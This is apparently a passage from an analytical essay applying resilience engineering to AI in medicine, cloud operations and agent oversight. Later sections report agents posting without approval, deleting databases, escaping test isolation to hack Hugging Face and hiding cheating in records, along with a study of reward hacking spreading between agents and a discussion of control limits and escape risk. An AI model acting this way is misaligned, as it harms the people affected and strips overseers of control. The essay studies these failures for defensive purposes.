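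Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in The Lancet paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The detection rates in this table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

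| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI therefore found more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rate of these cancers more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and it narrowly did so.

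AI warnings about deteriorating patients can also help, even though the Ohio State experiment shows how they can harm. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an AI warning system that builds on nurses' expertise in spotting patients who are getting worse. In a study, it shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5 per cent.

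### Why both results can be true

The Swedish trial measured the average result over all the women it screened, while the nursing experiment separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. An AI can improve the average result while worsening it for patients whose cases it gets wrong, as the +43 per cent in the earlier calculation shows.

Some women in the Swedish trial may have lost out in this way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined earlier Norwegian mammograms from women who developed cancer between screenings. The AI had given its top score to only about 45 per cent of them. Under the Swedish rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the rest. Nobody knows how many of those cancers a second radiologist would have found, since some may not have been visible yet. The trial shows that gains elsewhere outweighed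 any such losses.

The AI was also used differently in Sweden, where it mainly determined how much attention each mammogram got, and a radiologist still read every one. In the nursing experiment, the red bar showed the AI's answer to the question the participant was trying to answer. Reading mammograms is also a narrow, repetitive task that suits AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for tasks of this kind in breast screening and colonoscopy.

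Another design protects the radiologist's judgement more directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design performed better than conventional reading. It takes more of radiologists' time than the Swedish approach, because two of them still read every mammogram, but a low AI score cannot lead them to dismiss something they have seen.

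Good average results may also fail to carry over to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI found more cancers than the first radiologist to read each mammogram. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones. A trial run like this is a relatively cheap way to find such problems before they affect patients.

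### Woods's proposals for AI agents

The AI in these studies gave advice or sorted images. In his December 2025 slides, Woods discusses networks of people and AI agents that act, and sets out five ways to stop them from getting in each other's way. Suppose a hospital's charge nurse supervises one agent that assigns beds, another that books scans and a third that sends porters to move patients.

**Investigators should study how automation helped and hindered**, as Rayo and colleagues did for eighteen aviation events. If a patient in the imaginary hospital missed an operation, investigators would reconstruct what each agent had read and changed, and what the charge nurse believed at the time. They should also study days when someone caught a problem early, as Safety-II recommends. This work requires good records. Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* advises companies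 to record what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on the change next. Companies should also record what each agent had permission to do, the equivalent of the autopilot mode that no recorder stored at Strasbourg. Keeping records barely slows the agents down, so the main demand is on the investigators' time.

If the porter agent starts working from an outdated list of closed wards, the charge nurse should be able to stop it from sending porters while it continues to answer questions. Ordinary software permissions can already do much of this, but the nurse, like many airline crews, lacks a clear view of which agent controls what. The larger cost is keeping enough staff to take over from the agent. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people cannot really control automation if their workload forces them to rely on it. A hospital that has closed its porters' desk to save money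 has nobody to take over.

**Showing what agents will do next.** Woods calls a display of agents' upcoming actions a What's Next diagram. It could show the charge nurse that the bed agent will give away a patient's bed at two o'clock, although the scan agent predicts the patient won't be back until three. His group has made an online demonstration and some custom examples, but he says no tools exist yet for doing this at scale. Language-model agents are also harder to predict than autopilots. An autopilot follows fixed rules, so a display can calculate its next mode change, but a language-model agent may depart from the plan it has just given. The hospital could require the agent to update the display and wait before departing from its plan, but that would slow the agent down. Columbia Engineering suggests having agents simulate dozens of actions before choosing one. If each simulation costs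 as much as the action itself, the computing bill would be dozens of times higher, an expense worth paying only for actions that are hard to undo.

An agent should adapt before saturation by asking for help while it still has capacity for manoeuvre. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) tested this idea with 15 people, mostly students, in a simple flight simulator. The autopilot flew until a severe fault occurred, and then a sound told the person to take over. The sound came immediately after the fault, 1.1 seconds later or 5.5 seconds later. The 1.1-second delay was calculated from a model of when a pilot monitoring the autopilot's remaining capacity would notice the trouble.

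From the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it, the aircraft's tracking error grew by 26 with the capacity-based timing, 82 with the immediate alert and 216 with the late one. Over the whole flight the differences were much smaller, with errors of 348, 354 and 383 respectively, and the capacity-based timing was not significantly better than the immediate alert. No timing had a clear advantage for a milder fault, which only three people faced. The experiment is decent evidence against handing over late, but it does not establish the best time to hand over.

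The bed agent could count free beds and call the charge nurse when six are left. The number of beds it should keep free depends on how long staff need to open another ward. With this approach, some beds will sit idle and some calls will be unnecessary.

To test coordination under disruption, testers would let the agents and staff settle into normal work, then close a ward or take the scan agent offline. They would measure how well both adjusted, and whether work resumed properly while the effects of the disruption lingered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method for measuring people and machines before, during and after a disturbance in a simulation. Its expert committee found the method promising but wanted more research to validate it.

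Simulation gives designers a cheaper way to start. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) presents software that simulates different ways for people and robots to share work before anyone builds a prototype, and applies it to a disaster-response case. Such a simulation can show that a plan leaves one person with too much to do at once, but not how a tired charge nurse will react to three agents that disagree. The hospital needs an exercise with real staff to learn that, which takes the participating nurses away from patients while it lasts.

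## Software operations: cloud outages and AI coding agents

Companies that run large online services learn from outages how their staff respond when automated agents interfere with each other, whereas a hospital has to stage an exercise to find out. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had a severe outage on 20 October 2025 after two copies of the same program interfered with each other. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it took down the messaging service Signal for hours, as well as Amazon's own video and music streaming.

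The automation involved in the DynamoDB outage was conventional. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes programmed components that followed fixed rules and does not mention AI.

### How the address record became empty

Computers find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. The outage involved the name for DynamoDB, a database in AWS's Northern Virginia region that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB sits behind a very large number of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Its addresses change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine breaks, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

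Two kinds of program did this work. The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan listing which of them should receive traffic and how much. The Enactors applied the plans. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so the updates would continue if one failed.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, Pacific time, they interacted as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
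2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The plan that the slow Enactor had just put in force was one of them.
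5. Deleting that plan removed every address from the record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. It is also a clear case of literal-minded automation, because the slow Enactor relied on an outdated check and the clean-up relied on the assumption that no old plan was in use. The race was possible only because AWS ran spare copies of the Enactor for safety.

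Ordinary hazard analysis could have caught the fault. Analysts using Leveson's method check whether each action would be dangerous at the wrong time, and deleting the plan in use obviously would be. A rule against deleting that plan would have kept the addresses in place. But AWS describes the interaction as unlikely, and no one noticed the fault until an unusual delay coincided with a clean-up.

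### Why the outage outlasted the repair

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours longer, because the first fault had caused others that continued after it was fixed.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, failed next. A management program keeps a "lease" on each physical server by checking it every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual machines that had already started kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

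When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers. The attempts timed out before they could finish, and the program put them back in the queue, which led to what AWS calls congestive collapse.

An invented example shows how a program can work at full speed without doing anything useful. Suppose 60,000 servers need leases, the program can handle 1,000 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. The program renews 10,000 leases in the first ten minutes. The other 50,000 attempts then expire, and 50,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the program works through the expired attempts first, it takes 50 minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then, so it never renews another lease. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit 10,000 servers at a time, the program renews the remaining 50,000 leases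 in 50 minutes.

AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. The restarts cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

That exposed another backlog, in the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines. It had hours of changes left to process, so some machines started without a working connection. The load balancers' automatic health checks then failed on healthy equipment. The checks removed it from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the safeguard off, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

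Like MCAS, the safeguard made things worse by acting on false readings. But AWS's engineers had better controls than the Ethiopian pilots. They could slow the lease program without stopping it, and turning off the safeguard did not take away a tool they needed for the recovery.

A backup for customer support failed in a different way. The support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that held account information began returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond successfully, but had not planned for invalid responses. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

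AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Two of its other remedies would help regardless of what caused the trouble, unlike Waymo's alert for questions about dark traffic signals. AWS is limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and it will slow incoming work according to the length of the queue. It is also building tests of the lease program's recovery, which its earlier tests of large-scale operation had not covered well enough.

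### What engineers know about their own systems

AWS's account gives the times and the repairs but includes little about how the engineers worked out what to do. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* examines that reasoning. It describes a workshop in New York in March 2017, named after the storm that stranded the visitors there. About 20 people took part, from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Woods's laboratory at Ohio State University. Each company presented an incident that its engineers had contained.

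One incident began when a team setting up a single test server changed an installation script to fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. Several hundred other servers used the same script, and an automatic process that ran every ten minutes began to update them too. The new version would not start. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost those. The site stayed up because automatic updates happened to be broken on a few servers.

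The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the rest. According to SNAFUcatchers, mistakes like this are normal, because nobody can see software running. Engineers see text and graphs on a screen and use a mental model of the system to infer what the software is doing. Each person's model is incomplete, differs from their colleagues', and becomes outdated as other people change the system. The workshop report uses the name Woods' theorem for the claim that the accuracy of any single agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system becomes more complex. The claim is a generalisation from experience and has no mathematical proof.

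Recovery therefore depended on combining partial models and correcting them quickly. Engineers formed hypotheses, tested them and dropped most of them. Colleagues, sometimes without being asked, contributed what they knew about other parts of the system. One participant said that the group's skill was in updating its model efficiently, and that the model was not particularly good to begin with.

Combining knowledge takes time that engineers may not have. Someone has to tell each newcomer what has happened and what the team has already tried, and the people who can explain it best are busy with the repair. People who have worked together before can brief each other in fewer words. SNAFUcatchers also found that experts may need regular contact with a system to help immediately in an emergency.

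Engineers can also lose the tools they need. In another of the incidents, a program that processed logs had slowed down. The company recorded every command its engineers typed, and those records went through the same logging system. Each command they used to investigate therefore hung and added to the congestion. The report calls such circular dependencies strange loops. AWS had them too. Its engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and many customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their systems.

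The workshop examined only three incidents, which the companies picked. All three responses succeeded, so the workshop could not compare them with responses that failed. It presented no data for its most striking claim, that all such platforms would stop working within a year without engineers' continuous effort. Its account of partial knowledge is more convincing, because engineers from very different businesses recognised each other's surprises. The AWS engineers' experience also supports it, since they had to deal with a collapse for which nobody had written a procedure.

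### What developers check when an agent writes the code

Engineers learn much of what they know about a system by building and changing it, so they may learn less if an AI agent does that work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise such agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience.

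The developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

Few of them could review everything it produced, so they relied on shortcuts:

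| What developers relied on | What it replaced | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | Checking what the agent did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Passing tests | Reading the code | The tests may not cover the fault |
| A quick look at the code or the agent's summary | A full review | A small error is easy to miss in a large change |
| The agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar tool | The developer's own judgement | The developer may not recognise a mistake |

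One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organised in order to make a very small change, such as a different font size. One exception was a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know exactly how the code worked.

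The agents were also hard to observe and redirect. One developer estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another found that correcting an agent halfway through a task did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Woods and Sarter criticised cockpit automation for limiting pilots to a similar choice between leaving it alone and switching it off. Switching off is much less risky for a developer than for a pilot, who still has to fly the aircraft.

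Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review. That is reasonable for a prototype or a small, well-tested change. One developer went further and argued that people who took full responsibility for the tests would never need to read the code. But the tests would then have to cover everything that could go wrong, and resilience engineers say nobody can list all of that. To catch AWS's race condition, for example, a test would have had to delay one Enactor while another finished and cleaned up.

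The study describes developers' habits but does not measure how many errors developers missed. The researchers and twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft. Most tasks were small enough that watching the agent seemed unnecessary. The shortcuts become riskier on longer tasks because the agent makes more decisions between the plan and the final review.

The interviews and the STELLA workshop together suggest a problem that would appear only during an outage. If developers approve code they have not read closely, each of them will have less knowledge to contribute in the next emergency. Neither study tested this. An agent might also help developers learn the code, and one developer found it useful to have an agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Such a diagram is not an independent check on the code, because the same agent may have misunderstood both.

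### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In an August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and argue that this loss of understanding gets worse over time. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking its user to approve the next step. Users grow tired and approve requests without much thought. They also do less of the work themselves, so their skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless oversight could shape later models, because developers often train models on human feedback.

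One proposal is for agents to pause for review at well-chosen points and for interfaces to help people regain a sense of what is going on. Companies would also rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps their skills up. These measures would use up some of the time that agents save, so a company under pressure to be efficient may drop them.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from the Microsoft interviews, and Samir Passi worked on both papers, so the two papers are not independent. Other evidence concerns essay writing and conversations with chatbots. A more direct test would follow the same developers for a year, occasionally plant errors in their agents' work and see whether the developers caught fewer as the year went on. It would also need to count the agents' own errors, since weaker supervision matters less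 if the agents make fewer errors.

*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) found that chatbots continued to surprise eight Master's students in Paris even after repeated use. The students used the chatbots in internships and research jobs. Over seven months, the researchers collected more than 600 conversations, 400 pages of notes and 30 hours of group discussion. They compare the students' experience to automation surprises in cockpits. Supervisors might make up for some of the lost skill if AI systems became predictable with practice, but the study found little sign of this.

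One student found that the more precisely she worded a request, the more random the results seemed. Another added the phrase "this is very important for my work" to his prompts, largely because it made him feel he had tried hard enough. These students often could not tell what had caused a bad answer, so they could not learn what to do differently next time, whereas an A320 pilot misled by the descent display could at least learn which button to check.

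The students were experienced only in that they had used chatbots for months. They were not software engineers and were not supervising agents, and they used models from late 2024 and early 2025. The study is good evidence that practice alone does not always make a language model predictable to its users, but it cannot show whether a developer who works with a newer agent all day has the same trouble.

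### Damage from an agent's advice and from its actions

In early 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to an internal data leak. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. When an employee followed the flawed advice, large amounts of company and user data became visible to staff who had no permission to see them.

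The data remained exposed for about two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

The agent exceeded its authority by posting, but the post did no damage until a person acted on it. Requiring approval would have given the first engineer a chance to spot the error, but that might not have been enough, since the second employee also had a chance to spot it and didn't. As with the nurses who saw misleading predictions, people can cause harm by following an AI's bad advice even when the AI itself can't change anything.

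Other agents have done damage directly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. No supervisor could be expected to step in that quickly, since the Strasbourg crew missed their excessive descent for almost a minute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season.

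These cases show that watching an agent is a poor defence against fast, irreversible actions. A company can instead deny the agent permission to delete live data, delay every deletion by a day, or keep backups where the agent can't reach them, all without having to predict why the agent will go wrong. The cases do not show how often agents cause harm, or whether they do so more often than people, who also delete databases and give colleagues bad advice.

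### AI agents as incident responders

So far, people have done the adapting when automation failed. One objection is that AI agents could do it too. An agent can read code it did not write, search far more logs than a tired engineer can, and read every past incident report. At the STELLA workshop, someone joked that their company's collection of these reports was a "write-only memory" because hardly anyone consulted it. An agent that had followed an incident from the start would also not need a colleague to stop and explain it.

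AWS's timeline gives an idea of how much a faster response might save:

| Problem | What engineers had to do | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Empty address record | Find the cause | 50 minutes |
| Empty address record | Restore the addresses | A further 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Stuck lease renewals | Find a remedy that worked and start applying it | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Load-balancer errors | Notice them and turn off the safeguard | 4 hours 6 minutes |

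A faster repair could also have shortened the rest of the outage. Leases kept expiring while DynamoDB was unreachable. If an agent had restored the addresses within ten minutes, far fewer servers would have needed new leases, and the later failures might never have happened. This is a strong argument for AI responders, and resilience engineers should accept it, since Woods also stresses the danger of responding too late.

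However, this is an estimate of what speed could achieve, not a measurement of AI at work. SNAFUcatchers report that all the companies at the workshop had connected automation to the chat systems their engineers used during incidents, with "mixed" results. Nobody said that a chat program had helped or hindered communication in the three incidents they discussed. But the chat programs of 2017 had little in common with today's language models, so their record is a weak reason to doubt current agents.

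A good test would give teams realistic faults, with and without an agent, and measure the time to a correct repair. It should include faults unlike any in past reports, and some that the agent misdiagnoses at first. Testers should also count repairs that made matters worse. An agent that halves the average repair time could still do more harm than good if it occasionally restarts the wrong system and turns a small fault into a day-long outage. An average can hide such harm, as the nursing experiment showed.

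### When the agents share a blind spot

Agents that check each other's diagnoses help much less if they make the same mistakes, as with the cockpit systems that relied on one bad sensor. Suppose each agent misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, two agents will both miss 1 per cent of faults, and three will all miss 0.1 per cent. If instead 6 per cent of faults fall in a blind spot that all the agents share, each agent still misses 10 per cent overall, and their other mistakes are independent, then two agents will both miss about 6.2 per cent. Three will all miss about 6 per cent, and adding more agents can't bring the figure below that.

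*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this monoculture collapse, meaning that agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The paper distinguishes it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Having each agent reach a diagnosis before it sees the others' answers would reduce conformity bias but would not remove blind spots the agents share.

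Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers were similar. That confidence is justified only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. AWS's three Enactors ran independently in separate places but followed the same logic, and none of them could repair the record after it became empty.

Copies of one model start with the same training, whereas engineers who have worked on different parts of a system know different things about it. Human teams still have shared blind spots, as NASA did about foam striking the Space Shuttle. A company can make its agents more varied by using models from different developers and giving them different sources of data. It would then have to test the agents on known faults to see whether their mistakes differ.

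A cloud outage can also make many agents unavailable at once. During the AWS outage, the service that issues temporary security credentials returned errors until 1:19 a.m., and some users could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m. An AI responder that depended on either would have been locked out for the first hour and a half, when a quick repair would have done the most good. If its model also ran in the affected region, it might not have worked at all. A company can avoid this circular dependency by running the responder elsewhere and giving it a separate way in, but it must then secure and test that access too.

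People are still needed for the incidents that agents misdiagnose or cannot reach. If agents handle everything else, those people will get little practice, as Bainbridge warned. A company could have engineers fix some minor faults by hand, with an agent ready to take over if the repair takes too long. Customers would wait slightly longer for those repairs, but the engineers would still know the system when a serious outage came.

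The company can also limit what any responder may do before a person has reviewed its diagnosis. AWS's new cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove is a model for this, because it limits the damage from a false reading even if nobody has noticed the error. An AI responder could read logs and restart one machine at a time without approval, but need approval to restart a whole region. Such a limit protects the company only if the agent cannot get around it, and OpenAI's July 2026 incident raised doubts about that.

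## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: AI that works around its limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models when the models got past the restrictions isolating them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 700 agents took part. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier.

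### What OpenAI's teams knew

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that nobody yet understood what this meant for containing the models. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

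Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage of that service. Responders investigated the next day and found evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were getting past their restrictions again. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

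Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Scattered knowledge and an early restart

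OpenAI's evidence was scattered across its teams, a pattern Woods sees in brittle organisations. The May team had seen agents break communication rules, the June responders had connected such behaviour to a hacking test, and the July leaders were dealing with a broken service. Together, these observations suggested that the agents would look for another way out if the company closed one.

The restart also resembles the release of the Lion Air 737 MAX in Jakarta after engineers had worked on only the faults the captain listed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing before it understood why its agents had been attacking the service. It could have restarted with less risky evaluations, or with fewer agents and someone watching them.

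Schedule pressure may have contributed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months earlier, and that the executives told them testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. This recalls the countdown screensaver at NASA, but it does not show that a deadline caused the restart on 7 July. In its account, OpenAI says only that the repairs were in place by then.

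Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That is true, but the signs are much easier to recognise now that everyone knows which ones mattered. If a company received 300 alerts about odd agent behaviour in six weeks and stopped all testing for four hours to investigate each one, the pauses would total 1,200 hours, more than the 1,008 hours in six weeks. Some triage is unavoidable, so anyone judging the June decision needs to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

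The argument that the problem was clear only in hindsight is a weaker defence of the restart. By 5 July the responders had evidence that something had taken over a service inside a supposedly isolated test environment. They did not need to know about Hugging Face to ask who had done it and why. Ordinary security practice would prompt the same questions, so the case does not prove that companies need a special theory of resilience. Resilience engineering is more useful for explaining why people who each knew part of the answer did not put the parts together.

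The public record of the earlier weeks also comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able, among other things, to search training data for similar incidents and test whether removing parts of the data changes the behaviour.

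### When cheating spreads between agents

OpenAI found that its agents took on goals from each other's messages. An experiment can separate that influence from other factors, which is hard to do in an investigation after the event.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, while those that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

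Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. In many of them, an agent could read its teammates' code from the previous round, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The model that Vaid used most, gpt-5.6-luna, gave these results in several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
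| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn from it, so cheats could spread even after the reviewer caught them. Warnings worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat.

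Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

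These rates would not apply to most work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment. It varied by model too, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company cannot assume that one developer's models will never copy cheats.

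The experiments are still strong evidence against assuming that adding agents makes a system safer. Suppose three agents do the same task and each cheats 7 per cent of the time. If they work independently, all three cheat about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.07³). If the second and third of these same agents first see the cheat marked as accepted, and each copies it 94 per cent of the time, all three cheat about 6 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.94²), or roughly 180 times as often.

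A company can reduce this risk by having agents finish their work before they see each other's, and by accepting code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. But agents that cannot communicate can't warn each other or pool what they know the way the STELLA engineers did. One compromise is to let agents share warnings immediately but share solutions only after someone has checked them.

### A machine with the wrong goal

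OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe from which society could not recover, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control. Resilience engineers developed their ideas from crashes, outages and disasters that most of the surrounding system survived, so those ideas may not apply to such a catastrophe.

One reason for doubt is that Woods's literal-minded machine has a sensible goal but a false model of the world. MCAS would not have intervened if its sensor reading had been correct. Better information does not restrain a system with an unintended goal, and may help the system achieve it.

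OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test, and some went well outside the task to do so. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Some agents also tried to tamper with the records of their work to hide their cheating. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious aims.

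Many agents had already found an answer that would have counted, but falsely believed that the marking would also check how they had found it. So they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores. Correcting that belief might have shortened the intrusion, but the agents would still have cheated.

This is a serious gap in the school's theory of automation. A display of what an agent will do next is less useful if the agent may conceal its plans, and redirectability depends on the agent accepting correction. Resilience engineers can reply that limits on authority work whatever the cause of the misbehaviour.

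The reply is right as long as the limit holds. OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways around their restrictions, which MCAS never did with the cutout switches. Engineers therefore have to test each limit against an agent that is trying to get past it. They also need alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so that agents try less often. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A company that runs millions of tasks would still need limits that stop the remaining attempts.

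### Surviving the first surprise

People usually become better at adapting by living through failures. AWS changed its software after its outage, and Waymo changed its cars after the blackout. But if the first failure of a new kind is bad enough, nobody can make changes afterwards. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

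Woods recommends building up reserves beforehand. For AI, these could include staff who can run a service by hand, backups that no agent can reach, and a way to shut agents down without relying on the network they use. The reserves have to be protected from the failure itself, unlike the electrical equipment at Fukushima.

Companies can also make deployment reversible. A hospital that introduces an AI scheduling system could start with one ward, keep the old system working, and switch back to it for a day every month. If the switch becomes harder each time, the hospital is losing its ability to go back. It could find this out before the AI runs every ward, though maintaining two systems costs money the hospital probably hoped to save.

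Gradual deployment is weakest against a system that behaves well while it has little authority and badly once it has more, because such a system would pass every early stage. Judging whether good behaviour will continue is a problem for alignment research, and having spare staff does not solve it. Woods also accepts that some events would exceed any reserve. His theory gives people a reason to put preventing those events first, but it offers little help with how to prevent them.

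### Agents that act faster than people

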